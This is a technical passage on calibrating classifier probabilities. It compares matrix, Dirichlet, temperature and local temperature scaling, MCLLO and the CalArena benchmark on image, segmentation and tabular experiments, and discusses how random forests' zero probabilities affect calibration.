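The structured matrix scaling of Berta and colleagues tries to adjust automatically to the amount of data. It first applies temperature scaling, because the effect of a penalty depends on the size of the logits, and a very confident network would otherwise need different settings from a cautious one. It then fits a matrix $W = I + \text{diag}(v) + M$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $v$ adjusts the diagonal and $M$ contains only off-diagonal entries. With $n$ calibration examples, the fit minimises

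$$\text{log loss} + \frac{K}{n}\lVert b\rVert^2 + \frac{K}{n}\lVert v\rVert^2 + \frac{K(K-1)}{n}\lVert M\rVert^2 .$$

If $b$, $v$ and $M$ are all zero, only temperature scaling remains, so the penalties pull the calibrator towards it. More data weakens the pull and more classes strengthen it, especially for $M$. With 5,000 examples and 10 classes, the factors are 0.002 for $b$ and $v$ and 0.018 for $M$. With 100 classes, they are 0.02 and 1.98. So the off-diagonal entries, which are most likely to overfit, stay near zero unless many examples support them.

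Kull and colleagues had done the opposite, dividing the penalty on the off-diagonal entries by the number of those entries. Berta and colleagues searched for good settings on 33 tabular datasets and found that penalties that grew with the number of parameters generally did better. They kept the simple formula above because the best settings from the search did no better on 32 other datasets.

The penalties made a large difference. On the 1,365 tabular experiments described in the previous section, unregularised matrix scaling raised the log loss by 0.064 on average, while the structured version lowered it by 0.021. On CIFAR-100, unregularised matrix scaling raised the log loss of a 110-layer network by 35, while the structured version lowered it by 0.608. Temperature scaling alone lowered it by 0.602, so nearly all of the gain came from the one parameter that the two methods share. Structured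 matrix scaling had a larger advantage on an old five-layer network, where it lowered the log loss by 0.273, compared with 0.134 for temperature scaling.

Dirichlet calibration did poorly in the same comparison, raising the log loss of the 110-layer network by 0.40. The method itself is probably not at fault, since Kull and colleagues, whose stored logits Berta and colleagues reused, had lowered that network's log loss by about 0.60 with it. Kull and colleagues had tuned the penalties for each network, while Berta and colleagues, at least in their tabular experiments, fixed them at a default value to save time. A method that works at its default settings still has an advantage, since few users will tune the settings for every model.

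All of these variants of structured matrix scaling take log-probabilities as input, so they are shift-invariant whatever the fitted row sums.

### Raw logits against log-probabilities

Kull and colleagues expected the raw logits to have an advantage, because taking the softmax and then the logarithm loses information. With the same type of penalty, the matrix on raw logits had a lower log loss than the matrix on log-probabilities in 11 of their 14 networks, and a lower classwise calibration error in 8. The average improvement was less than 1%, while calibration improved on the uncorrected networks by more than 30%. So the offset may have carried a little information about errors in these networks, but not enough to matter in most uses.

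Semantic segmentation is a harder test. A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image, and computes separate logits for each pixel. The offset can therefore vary within one image as well as between images.

In July 2026 researchers published a direct comparison on three datasets. Cityscapes contains street scenes with 20 classes, BraTS contains three-dimensional scans of brains with tumours, with 5 classes, and Massachusetts Roads contains aerial photographs with 2 classes. For each dataset, the researchers trained five copies of nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network, from different random starting points and averaged their logits. They fitted every calibrator on 50 labelled images, chose its settings on another 24 to 50, and tested it on 169 to 400. They repeated this with three random divisions of the images.

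Some ensembles average the networks' probabilities instead of their logits, so the ensemble has no raw logits to calibrate. Applying matrix scaling to the logarithms of the averaged probabilities is Dirichlet calibration.

The team measured the offset by the log-sum-exp and computed its standard deviation across the pixels of each image. This averaged 1.1 on the road photographs, 2.5 on Cityscapes and 8.8 on BraTS. The last figure is close to the shift of 10 that took class 1 from 0.94 to 0.9995 in the example above. The offsets of single networks varied about as much, so the averaging did not cause the variation.

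The table compares matrix scaling on raw logits with both repairs. It also gives the Dice score, a standard measure of segmentation accuracy. For each class, the Dice score is twice the number of pixels that both the prediction and the true labels assign to the class, divided by the sum of the number the prediction assigns to it and the number the true labels assign to it. A perfect segmentation scores 100%.

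| Calibrator | Cityscapes: log loss | Dice | BraTS: log loss | Dice | Roads: log loss | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 79.4 | 0.523 | 76.9 | 0.088 | 76.7 |
| Matrix scaling, raw logits | 0.404 | 73.4 | 0.008 | 68.4 | 0.068 | 76.5 |
| Matrix scaling, equal row sums | 0.328 | 72.8 | 0.007 | 70.2 | 0.068 | 76.5 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.324 | 70.4 | 0.008 | 67.6 | 0.067 | 76.7 |
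| Temperature scaling | 0.338 | 79.4 | 0.029 | 76.9 | 0.068 | 76.7 |

On Cityscapes, both repairs lowered the log loss by about 0.08 compared with raw logits, with 95% confidence intervals from roughly 0.03 to 0.13. They also lowered the ECE from 4.5% to about 3.5%. Dirichlet calibration has as many parameters as matrix scaling on raw logits, so a difference in size can't explain its advantage.

On BraTS, none of the differences between the raw and repaired versions was statistically significant, although the offset varied most there. A widely varying offset therefore doesn't guarantee that a repair will help. One reason may be that a calibrator fitted on many different offsets can end up with nearly equal row sums. Another is that most of a brain scan is easy background, which dominates the average. Log loss fell hugely after any correction because the uncorrected ensemble labelled this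 background correctly but with much too little confidence.

On the road photographs, Dirichlet calibration was better than raw matrix scaling by a significant but tiny 0.0004, and the constrained matrix was no better. With only two classes, a matrix with equal row sums is the same as Platt scaling, which may be too simple here.

Unconstrained matrix scaling can choose any matrix, including those with equal row sums, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit, raw logits could never do worse than the constrained version. They did much worse on Cityscapes, so the fit must have either picked up accidental patterns in the 50 images or stopped before reaching the best matrix. Fifty images contain many pixels, but neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so they offer far less variety than the 5,000 separate photographs that Kull and colleagues used. This could be why raw logits came out slightly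 ahead in their experiment and well behind on Cityscapes. The constrained calibrator ignores the offset by design, so it does not have to learn to do so from the data.

The gap widened when the team altered the Cityscapes test images with noise, blur, fog, excess brightness or heavy compression, without refitting the calibrators. Under the strongest alterations, matrix scaling on raw logits had a log loss of 0.949, worse than the uncorrected ensemble's 0.893. The constrained matrix had a log loss of 0.764, and Dirichlet calibration had 0.757. Temperature scaling, which has one parameter, did better than all of these at 0.686.

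The team also repeated the Cityscapes comparison on SegFormer, a single network with a different design. The shift-invariant calibrator's log loss was 0.092 lower than that of the calibrator on raw logits, so the effect is not limited to nnU-Net.

### The loss of segmentation accuracy

Removing the offset did not stop the matrix methods from making the segmentation worse. On Cityscapes, the Dice score fell from 79.4 to 73.4 with raw logits, to 72.8 with equal row sums and to 70.4 with Dirichlet calibration. On BraTS, it fell from 76.9 to between 67.6 and 70.2. The road photographs were the only exception, with changes of at most 0.2 points.

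Matrix scaling can change the predicted class unless it reduces to temperature scaling, as Mattei and Loureiro proved. Here, most of these changes were not improvements. Of the Cityscapes pixels whose predicted class changed under raw matrix scaling, 50% went from right to wrong, 30% from wrong to right, and the rest from one wrong class to another. On BraTS, 75% went from right to wrong and 19% from wrong to right.

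On BraTS, only about 0.1% of the pixels changed class, but this made the segmentation much worse because the changes clustered along the edges of tumours, which occupy a small part of the scan. Log loss averages over all pixels, so these errors barely change it, whereas the Dice score measures each class separately. A hospital that calibrated the network this way would measure tumours less accurately, even though the network's log loss had improved greatly.

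To solve this, the team fits a separate matrix for each predicted class. If the network predicts "road", the calibrator uses the road matrix, which the team constrains to keep road the most probable class. The calibrator as a whole is no longer linear, so the proof of Mattei and Loureiro does not apply to it. The matrices are also shift-invariant. On the averaged logits, this calibrator had a log loss of 0.327 on Cityscapes and 0.007 on BraTS, about as good as the best matrix methods in the table. The Dice scores stayed at 79.4 and 76.9.

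Without the constraint, separate matrices for each class gave slightly worse log losses on both datasets and lowered the Dice scores to about 74. On the road photographs, however, the unconstrained version was slightly better calibrated, so keeping the predicted class can make calibration slightly worse. The number of parameters also grows with the cube of the number of classes, reaching about 8,000 for the 20 classes of Cityscapes.

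The case for using any of these matrices on Cityscapes seems weak. Temperature scaling had a log loss of 0.338, only slightly above the best, and an ECE of 1.2%, compared with 3.4% or more for every matrix method on the averaged logits. It also leaves every predicted label unchanged. The case for the matrices is stronger on BraTS, where their log loss was about a quarter of temperature scaling's.

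### Local temperature scaling

Giving each pixel its own temperature also adds flexibility without changing any labels. Ding, Han and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* because networks tend to be reliable inside objects and unreliable at their edges, so one temperature can't suit both. They train a small convolutional network that takes the image and the logits of all its pixels and outputs a positive temperature $T(x)$ for each pixel $x$. The calibrator divides the logits at $x$ by $T(x)$ and applies the softmax. The method doesn't need access to the classifier's hidden layers.

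Dividing logits by a given temperature is shift-invariant, but local temperature scaling predicts the temperatures with a small network, and adding a constant to the logits may change that network's output. The corrected probabilities then change too, except where all classes are tied. Nothing in the original design prevents this, but giving the network log-probabilities instead of logits does.

The July 2026 experiments compared the two inputs, using the same temperature network for both.

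| Dataset | Log loss, raw logits | Log loss, log-probabilities | ECE, raw logits | ECE, log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.344 | 0.342 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| BraTS | 0.018 | 0.014 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Roads | 0.067 | 0.066 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Log-probabilities did better in every row, but only the difference in ECE on the road photographs was statistically significant. On the most strongly altered Cityscapes images, log-probabilities lowered the log loss from 0.696 to 0.656. These results show no sign that the temperature network made good use of the offset.

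Local temperatures gave mixed results. On BraTS, their log loss was roughly half that of ordinary temperature scaling, but on Cityscapes a single temperature was slightly better. On BraTS, they also increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy when every confidence bin was weighted equally rather than by its number of pixels. The gap rose from 9.6% before any correction to 23.7% with raw logits and 21.6% with log-probabilities. The temperature network had learned to correct the background, which fills most of the scan, but had made the confidence of less certain pixels less reliable.

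## A calibrator for probabilities only, tested on a neural network and a random forest

In February 2026, Vennos and colleagues published Multicategory Linear Log Odds (MCLLO), a calibration method that needs only a model's probabilities. It improved the calibration of both models they tested, an image network and a random forest. They offer it as an alternative to temperature scaling and vector scaling, which they believe work only for someone who can read a network's logits. But MCLLO's formula shows that temperature scaling would also have worked on the random forest.

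### The formula

MCLLO picks one class as a baseline and corrects the odds of every other class against it. If class $K$ is the baseline, $p$ the original prediction and $q$ the corrected one, then

$$\log\frac{q_j}{q_K} = \log \delta_j + \gamma_j \log\frac{p_j}{p_K}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, K-1.$$

The scale $\gamma_j$ works like the inverse of a temperature, so a value below 1 moves the odds towards even. The shift $\delta_j$ multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The corrected probabilities must sum to one, which gives

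$$q_K = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{m<K} \delta_m (p_m/p_K)^{\gamma_m}}, \qquad q_j = q_K\, \delta_j \left(\frac{p_j}{p_K}\right)^{\gamma_j}.$$

The example network outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox when the true frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). With fox as the baseline, the predicted odds are 6 for cat and 3 for dog, but the correct odds are 2 and 1/3. Scales of 1 and shifts of 1/3 and 1/9 correct both.

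For $K$ classes, MCLLO has $K-1$ scales and $K-1$ shifts, so it has $2(K-1)$ parameters, or 18 for ten classes. With two classes, it is the same as Platt scaling on the log-odds.

Vennos and colleagues fit the parameters by maximum likelihood, that is, by minimising the log loss on the calibration set. They use BFGS, a standard algorithm that follows the slope of the loss and estimates its curvature. They also prove that the loss is convex in $\gamma$ and $\log\delta$, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum.

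Although they designed MCLLO for probabilities, it gives the same result from raw logits, because $\log(p_j/p_K)$ equals $z_j - z_K$. It is in fact a restricted form of matrix scaling. For three classes, the matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} \gamma_1 & 0 & -\gamma_1 \\ 0 & \gamma_2 & -\gamma_2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row sums to zero, so MCLLO is shift-invariant even when the scales differ, whereas vector scaling is not. MCLLO is also a special case of Kull and colleagues' Dirichlet calibration, which Vennos and colleagues did not include in their comparison.

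### A test for calibration

If all the scales and shifts are 1, MCLLO changes nothing. Vennos and colleagues use this to test whether a model needs correction at all. They fit MCLLO to a set of predictions and compare the likelihood $\mathcal{L}$ of the observed classes with and without the correction:

$$\lambda = -2 \log \frac{\mathcal{L}(\delta = \gamma = 1)}{\mathcal{L}(\hat\delta, \hat\gamma)}$$

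The statistic $\lambda$ equals $2n$ times the amount by which the fitted correction lowers the average log loss on the $n$ examples. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive $\lambda$, because a flexible correction always fits some chance pattern in the examples. In large samples, this $\lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2(K-1)$ degrees of freedom. For ten classes, its average is 18, and it exceeds 28.9 only 5% of the time.

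Unlike ECE, the test has a natural threshold, and it considers every class instead of just the top one. But it can detect only the kinds of error that MCLLO can correct. A model that is overconfident at moderate probabilities and underconfident at extreme ones could pass if the two errors balanced out. Using the test to compare calibrators therefore favours MCLLO and similar methods. The test also becomes more sensitive as the sample grows, so with a very large sample it will reject models whose errors are too small to matter.

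Vennos and colleagues call this, to their knowledge, the first fully described and demonstrated test of whether predictions are calibrated. That seems too strong, since Cox tested yes-or-no forecasts with a fitted slope in 1958, and Kull and colleagues used a more general test on networks in 2019. Kull and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of random labels from a network's predicted probabilities and computed the ECE for each set. After temperature scaling, one network's real ECE was lower than only 170 of the 10,000 simulated values, a p-value of 0.017. Their test doesn't assume any particular form of error, but unlike the fitted parameters of MCLLO, it doesn't show how to correct one.

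### The image network

In the first study, a VGG network, an image classifier designed in 2014, classified 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Vennos and colleagues fitted the calibrators on 8,000 of the predictions and tested them on the other 2,000. Besides temperature and vector scaling, they tried a version of histogram binning and a 2015 method by Xu, Davoine and Denœux. They computed ECE with about $\sqrt{n}$ bins. The p-values come from their own test, which rejects calibration when the p-value is below 0.05.

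| Calibrator | ECE | p-value | Accuracy | Predicted classes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035 | < 0.001 | 93.0% | – |
| MCLLO | 0.021 | 0.133 | 93.1% | 1.95% |
| Vector scaling | 0.020 | 0.142 | 93.1% | 1.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.020 | 0.002 | 93.0% | 0% |
| Binning | 0.025 | 0.337 | 93.2% | 0.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.052 | < 0.001 | 93.0% | 0% |

Temperature scaling did as well on ECE with one parameter as MCLLO did with 18. This is partly because MCLLO's nine fitted scales were all between 0.62 and 0.73, which corresponds to temperatures between about 1.4 and 1.6, so one shared temperature was nearly right for every class.

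The shifts differed much more. With truck as the baseline, the shift was 3.1 for dog and 2.0 for cat, but only 0.7 for automobile. Temperature scaling has no shifts, so it couldn't correct these differences. Vennos and colleagues' test rejected it, mainly because of dogs and cats, they conclude. Kull and colleagues had found the same weakness when they checked classwise calibration. Temperature scaling is therefore a poor choice here for anyone who needs a reliable probability for dog, though it could still be used to judge how far to trust the top class.

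MCLLO changed the predicted class for 39 of the 2,000 pictures. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points, or about two pictures, so most of these changes either cancelled each other out or replaced one wrong class with another.

### The random forest

The second study used a public dataset of 2,111 people in seven weight classes, from underweight to severely obese. Vennos and colleagues trained a random forest on three quarters of them and obtained its predictions for the remaining 528. They fitted the calibrators on 396 of those and tested them on the other 132.

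| Calibrator | ECE | p-value | Accuracy | Predicted classes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.014 | 78.8% | – |
| MCLLO | 0.073 | 0.167 | 81.1% | 2.27% |
| Binning | 0.083 | 0.068 | 81.0% | 3.03% |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.078 | 0.014 | 81.1% | 3.0% |

The forest's fitted scales ranged from 1.7 to 4.7, so it was underconfident, whereas the network was overconfident. Underconfidence is common in forests, and scikit-learn's guide gives Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's explanation. A forest averages its trees, so it can output a probability of 0 only if every tree does. The trees vary a lot, and because no probability can be below 0 or above 1, their errors at either end can only pull the average inwards. The forest therefore rarely outputs probabilities near 0 or 1, even when the evidence justifies them.

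The test set is too small to rank the calibrators. Suppose the 132 people fell evenly into nine bins and the forest was right about 80% of the time in each. Even a perfectly calibrated forest would then have an ECE of about 0.08 by chance. MCLLO's 0.073 is therefore about as good as can be expected, but the differences between 0.073, 0.078 and 0.083 mean very little. The gain in accuracy comes from three people whose predicted class changed from wrong to right.

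The table has no rows for temperature scaling or vector scaling. Vennos and colleagues left both out because a forest has no logits.

### Do temperature and vector scaling need the logits?

Temperature scaling doesn't need the logits, because it gives the same result from probabilities, and MCLLO contains it as a special case. If every scale in MCLLO is $1/T$ and every shift is 1, the formula becomes

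$$\frac{q_j}{q_K} = \left(\frac{p_j}{p_K}\right)^{1/T}.$$

Anyone who can run MCLLO can therefore run temperature scaling by fitting one shared scale and fixing the shifts at 1. The obesity study could have included temperature scaling without further access to the forest. Five of the six fitted scales were between 1.7 and 2.8, so a single temperature of about 0.45 might have removed much of the underconfidence.

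Vennos and colleagues also object that both methods can give different corrections to logits that encode the same probabilities. This is true only of vector scaling on raw logits, which requires access to the network. Vector scaling can instead take log-probabilities, without that access. This is the only version that can be used on a forest, so the user loses nothing by using it there.

Kull and colleagues applied temperature scaling to random forests in 2019, and Berta and colleagues have applied both of these methods to them.

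In *Temperature Scaling in Scikit-Learn*, the developer virchan recounts that the library's maintainers had doubts about how useful temperature scaling would be, because its effect on models other than neural networks was new to them. They agreed to add it after Holzmüller and his collaborators had tested it on boosted trees as well as networks. In July 2026, scikit-learn's source file *sklearn/calibration.py* still used a classifier's raw scores where they existed and its probabilities otherwise. The newer documentation for *CalibratedClassifierCV* describes the opposite order, with probabilities preferred.

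Temperature scaling can be applied to a random forest, but it may not help. In Kull and colleagues' experiments on forests, single trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, it had the same average rank by log loss as no correction. This might be because all three types of classifier often give a class a probability of exactly zero.

### Classes without votes

A random forest that computes probabilities by counting its trees' votes can classify well without giving good probabilities, as *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) points out. With two classes and 500 trees, 251 votes for the correct class are enough to classify correctly, but a good probability requires the share of votes to be close to the true probability. The smallest nonzero probability such a forest can give is 0.002, and a class with no votes gets zero.

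Averaging the trees' probabilities instead of their votes doesn't always avoid zeros, because a single tree can also give a class zero probability. A tree sorts its training examples into groups called leaves and estimates probabilities from the class frequencies in each leaf. *RCProb* (2026), which presents a method for extracting rules from tree ensembles, cites Provost and Domingos's example of a leaf that contains five examples, all of the same class. The tree gives that class a probability of 1 and all others zero, although five examples are weak evidence for certainty.

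Software has to replace these zeros before it can fit a logit method. Kull and colleagues replaced them with $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$, and scikit-learn adds $10^{-12}$ to every probability. The Laplace correction instead adds one imaginary example, or one imaginary vote, to each class.

These choices can matter more than the choice of calibrator. Suppose a forest of 100 trees outputs (0.8, 0.2, 0) for each of 100 calibration examples, of which 90 belong to class 1, nine to class 2 and one to class 3. Without the class 3 example, the fitted temperature would be 0.60, indicating that the forest is underconfident. Including it makes the temperature depend on the value that replaces the zero.

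| Replacement for the zero | Fitted temperature | Corrected probabilities | Log loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$ | 178 | (0.497, 0.493, 0.009) | 0.74 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 1.53 | (0.712, 0.288, 0.00000001) | 0.60 |
| 0.001 | 0.76 | (0.862, 0.138, 0.0001) | 0.40 |
| One extra vote for each class | 0.67 | (0.880, 0.118, 0.001) | 0.37 |

The lowest possible log loss here is 0.36, obtained by predicting the true frequencies (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). With the smallest constant, the single class 3 example would have a loss of 708 at a temperature of 1, more than all the others combined. The fit reduces this loss by raising the temperature until classes 1 and 2 are almost equally likely. With $10^{-12}$ the distortion is milder, but the forest still looks overconfident when it is underconfident. This kind of effect may have contributed to the poor results of temperature scaling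 in Kull and colleagues' experiments.

The value that replaces a zero should reflect how finely the forest can measure probability. If none of 100 trees votes for a class, its probability may well be below 1%, but the votes are no evidence that it is one in a trillion. The extra vote gives 1/103, which is much closer to the smallest probability that 100 trees can measure.

The drawback of smoothing is that it also changes predictions that were fine. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) compared calibration methods with and without the Laplace correction on 30 datasets. The correction generally improved log loss but tended to worsen accuracy and the Brier score. This makes sense, because one zero probability for the true class can outweigh a small deterioration in every other prediction under log loss, but not under the Brier score. Berta and colleagues chose the Brier score as their main measure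 partly because log loss can be infinite.

### The choice of baseline

Zeros cause an additional problem in MCLLO, because every correction involves the baseline class. Subtracting the formula for class $k$ from that for class $j$ gives

$$\log\frac{q_j}{q_k} = \log\frac{\delta_j}{\delta_k} + \gamma_j \log\frac{p_j}{p_K} - \gamma_k \log\frac{p_k}{p_K}.$$

The baseline probability $p_K$ cancels only if the two scales are equal. Otherwise, the corrected odds between cat and dog depend on the probability of truck, and with a different baseline they would depend on the probability of some other class. So the choice of baseline affects the result, unlike in ordinary multinomial logistic regression. Vennos and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the effect was very small in their experiments. This is easy to believe for the image network, because its scales were nearly equal.

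The forest's scales were less alike, and the value that replaces zeros could have a large effect if the baseline gets no votes. The baseline in the obesity study was normal weight, which might well get no votes for a severely obese person. One class had a scale of 4.7 and a shift of 0.002, and another had a scale of 2.4 and a shift of 1.2. Suppose that 2% of the trees vote for the first class, 98% for the second and none for normal weight. If 0.001 replaces the zeros, the first class gets a probability of about 0.0002. If $10^{-12}$ replaces them, it gets a probability of almost exactly 1.

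A calibration set with many such cases would probably have led to different parameters, so this extreme result is unlikely if the user treats zeros the same way in fitting and in use. But predictions could be badly wrong if the user changes the constant after fitting or if the calibration set contains few zeros. Smoothing the votes before fitting reduces the risk, as does choosing a baseline class that rarely gets zero votes.

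## CalArena, a benchmark that withholds the logits

Vennos and colleagues tried their probabilities-only calibrator on two models. *CalArena*, which Berta and colleagues published in May 2026, covers nearly 1,800 experiments, each consisting of one model's predictions on one dataset. It compares 19 calibrators for two classes and 19 for more than two. All work from probabilities, including those that researchers usually apply to logits.

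### The experiments

| Benchmark | Classes | Models | Datasets | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo-binary | 2 | 8 | 104 | 832 |
| TabArena-binary | 2 | 11 | 30 | 314 |
| CV-binary | 2 | 9 | 3 | 13 |
| TabRepo-multiclass | 3 or more | 8 | 65 | 520 |
| TabArena-multiclass | 3 or more | 11 | 8 | 84 |
| CV-multiclass | 3 or more | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| ImageNet-multiclass | 1,000 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

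TabRepo and TabArena are public collections of predictions on tabular data. The TabRepo models are logistic regression, five kinds of tree ensemble and two neural networks. The TabArena models are newer and include foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and need little or no training on a new one. The computer vision (CV) networks range from LeNet, a design from the 1990s, to recent vision transformers.

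Other researchers had already published the vision networks' logits, and Berta and colleagues converted them to probabilities. For five of the two-class vision experiments, they added up the predicted probabilities of CIFAR-10's six animal classes and, separately, those of its four machine classes.

The released files contain only probabilities and correct labels. Berta and colleagues explain in their code repository that to enter a new calibrator, a researcher writes one function that learns from probabilities and labels and another that returns corrected probabilities. Researchers therefore can't enter a calibrator that needs raw logits. Someone could restore the logits for the 41 vision experiments from the original files, but not for the other 1,750.

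### Scoring a calibrator

The main measure is the improvement in Brier score on the test data:

$$\Phi = \text{Brier score before correction} - \text{Brier score after correction}$$

A positive $\Phi$ always reflects better calibration, as explained earlier. But a calibrator can also raise the refinement loss by mapping different predictions to the same output, which lowers $\Phi$. In the earlier example, the predictions for ten inputs had a Brier score of 0.71, of which 0.19 was calibration loss. A calibrator that ignored the predictions and always returned the overall class frequencies, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), would be perfectly calibrated on those inputs. It would remove all the calibration loss but add 0.12 of refinement loss, so the Brier score would fall by only 0.07, to 0.64.

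Measures based on bins miss this damage. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) ranked 21 classifiers by a relative of ECE, and one that always output the class frequencies had the best average rank. In a more extreme case from *CalArena*, one form of histogram binning lowered the ECE on ImageNet by 2.8 percentage points and the accuracy by 74 points. For each class, this method sorts the images into ten bins of equal size. An ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of the images, so even if all of its examples fall into the top bin, they are only about 1% of that bin. A typical image is in the top bin of about a hundred classes, which all end up with nearly the same probability.

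Berta and colleagues rank the calibrators, along with the uncorrected model, by win rate. A method's win rate in one experiment is the share of the other methods that it beats on $\Phi$, and they average this over all experiments in a benchmark. With 20 methods, one that beats 15 of the other 19 has a win rate of 0.79. Win rates keep a few badly calibrated models from dominating the ranking, but they ignore the size of each win and depend on which other methods are included.

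### The case for withholding logits

CalArena withholds the logits because Berta and colleagues wanted to compare methods that work on any classifier, and probabilities are the output that all the classifiers in the benchmark share. They also had little choice for the tabular models, since nobody had stored the logits. But they object to using logits in principle too. They define post-hoc calibration as applying a function to the output of a frozen model, and argue that a method that uses the model's internal quantities therefore modifies the model instead of correcting it.

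This definition is doubtful. Reading a network's logits does not change its weights. The softmax has no fitted parameters, so whether its input or its output counts as the network's output is largely a matter of convention. The definition also fits the history of calibration poorly, because Platt scaling began with the scores of support vector machines. Scikit-learn's calibration tool still uses a linear support vector machine as its default classifier.

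A better argument for the restriction is that the benchmark's measure depends on it. Suppose a two-class network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.8 on 100 images and is right on 80 of them. It is perfectly calibrated on these images, with a Brier score of 0.32. Suppose also that the network is right on 48 of the 50 images where the offset is high, and on 32 of the 50 where it is low. A calibrator that had access to the offset would output 0.96 and 0.64, and the Brier score would fall to 0.27. Because the network was already perfectly calibrated, the whole gain would come from a lower refinement loss, and $\Phi$ would no longer measure calibration alone.

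Someone who just wants good probabilities would still benefit from that gain. Withholding the logits makes sense in a benchmark, but that is no reason to avoid using them in practice.

### What the logits would have added

Berta and colleagues checked whether the rule put any methods at a disadvantage by refitting temperature, vector and matrix scaling on the vision networks, whose logits they had. They used three versions of the input to separate the two ways the softmax can lose information.

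| Input | Keeps the offset | Avoids rounding in the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logits | Yes | Yes |
| Logits minus their log-sum-exp | No | Yes |
| Logarithms of the stored probabilities | No | No |

The first and second inputs differ only by the offset, which can affect vector and matrix scaling but not temperature scaling. The second and third differ only by rounding.

The comparison covered the 20 multiclass vision experiments and the eight on ImageNet. Berta and colleagues did not run matrix scaling on ImageNet because fitting it would take too long. None of the three methods performed worse with probabilities instead of logits. For temperature scaling, the Brier scores agreed to the fifth decimal.

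Vector scaling on raw ImageNet logits never beat the uncorrected model. On log-probabilities, its average improvement in Brier score was 0.0000, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.0032. It could have matched temperature scaling, which improved the score by 0.0032 ± 0.0025, by using equal weights and no biases. With 2,000 parameters, it probably overfitted, or the search stopped too early. Raw logits may make both problems worse, because unequal weights let the offset affect the prediction, as happened with matrix scaling on Cityscapes.

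The ablation is good evidence that these three standard methods don't need raw logits on image networks. None of the three was designed to use the offset, so the ablation is weak evidence about the offset's value. Berta and colleagues warn that new methods could be more sensitive to the choice of input.

### Scale without access

The two-class part of the benchmark supplied the earlier comparison of Platt scaling on log-odds, $\sigma(a\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b)$, and on plain probabilities, $\sigma(ap + b)$. Both versions receive the same probabilities, so any difference between them comes from the scale, not from access to the network. The table repeats the average improvements in Brier score, in hundredths, and adds their 95% confidence intervals.

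| Benchmark | Log-odds | Plain probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| TabRepo-binary | 0.30 ± 0.39 | 0.16 ± 0.39 |
| TabArena-binary | 0.25 ± 0.48 | 0.05 ± 0.46 |
| CV-binary | 3.39 ± 1.53 | 1.08 ± 1.15 |

The interval excludes zero only for log-odds on images. The two intervals in each row overlap, but this is weak evidence about which version is better, because the intervals mostly reflect how much the datasets differ. Both versions ran on the same datasets, so an interval for the difference between the versions would be more informative.

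There is also a mathematical reason to expect the plain version to do worse. Platt scaling on log-odds can leave a calibrated model unchanged, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The plain version has to distort even a perfectly calibrated model, because no slope and intercept make $\sigma(ap+b)$ equal to $p$ for every $p$. For example, if it keeps 0.5 and 0.9 where they are, it turns 0.7 into 0.75 and 0.99 into 0.94. On TabRepo-binary, its average improvement was positive but its win rate was below that of the uncorrected model, so it must have helped some models a lot while slightly harming many others.

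The same limitation can help when a model is confidently wrong. With the parameters in this example, the plain version never outputs more than 0.94, so no single mistake can add much log loss. This may explain why it did slightly better on images, where it lowered log loss by 1.10 ± 0.60, compared with 1.02 ± 0.57 for the log-odds version.

Averaged over the three two-class benchmarks, the methods with the highest win rates were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration. Beta calibration is a form of Platt scaling with separate slopes for the two logarithms:

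$$q = \sigma\bigl(a \log p - b \log(1-p) + c\bigr)$$

With $a = b$, it is the same as Platt scaling on log-odds. All three methods use a logarithmic scale. Spline calibration came fourth. It fits a smooth curve to the probabilities without assuming a logistic shape, so a sufficiently flexible method can apparently do well without the logarithmic form.

How much calibration helps depends on the model. On TabRepo-binary, the best calibrator won about 60% of its comparisons and the uncorrected model won about 50%, so no calibrator helped consistently. In the 13 image experiments, which use only three datasets, Platt scaling on log-odds won more than 80% and the uncorrected model won fewer than 20%.

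### A second test on two-class tables

In January 2026, Manokhin and Grønhaug had published a smaller comparison on the same 30 two-class TabArena datasets. They applied five model-agnostic calibrators to 21 classifiers, from naive Bayes to foundation models. The calibrators were Platt scaling, beta calibration, isotonic regression, Venn-Abers prediction and Pearsonify, a recent method that derives probabilities from intervals.

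Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. If the nine calibration examples with the highest scores are all positive, it gives a probability of 1 to any new case that scores higher still. Venn-Abers prediction is more cautious. It fits isotonic regression twice, once with the new case added as a negative example and once with it added as a positive one. In this example, the two fits give $p_0 = 0.9$ and $p_1 = 1$, which the method combines into

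$$\frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1} = \frac{1}{1.1} \approx 0.91.$$

The table shows the average change in log loss relative to the uncorrected classifier, and how often each method lowered it.

| Calibrator | Average change in log loss | Share of cases improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% |

Isotonic regression slightly raised the log loss on average, and Pearsonify raised it considerably. But isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7%, close to the 4.1% for Venn-Abers. In *CalArena*'s results on these datasets, isotonic regression also lowered the Brier score, by 0.0015, and raised the log loss, by 0.029, though neither change is statistically significant. The log loss probably rose because isotonic regression's step function outputs some probabilities of 0 and 1, which log loss penalizes far more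 heavily than the Brier score does when they are wrong.

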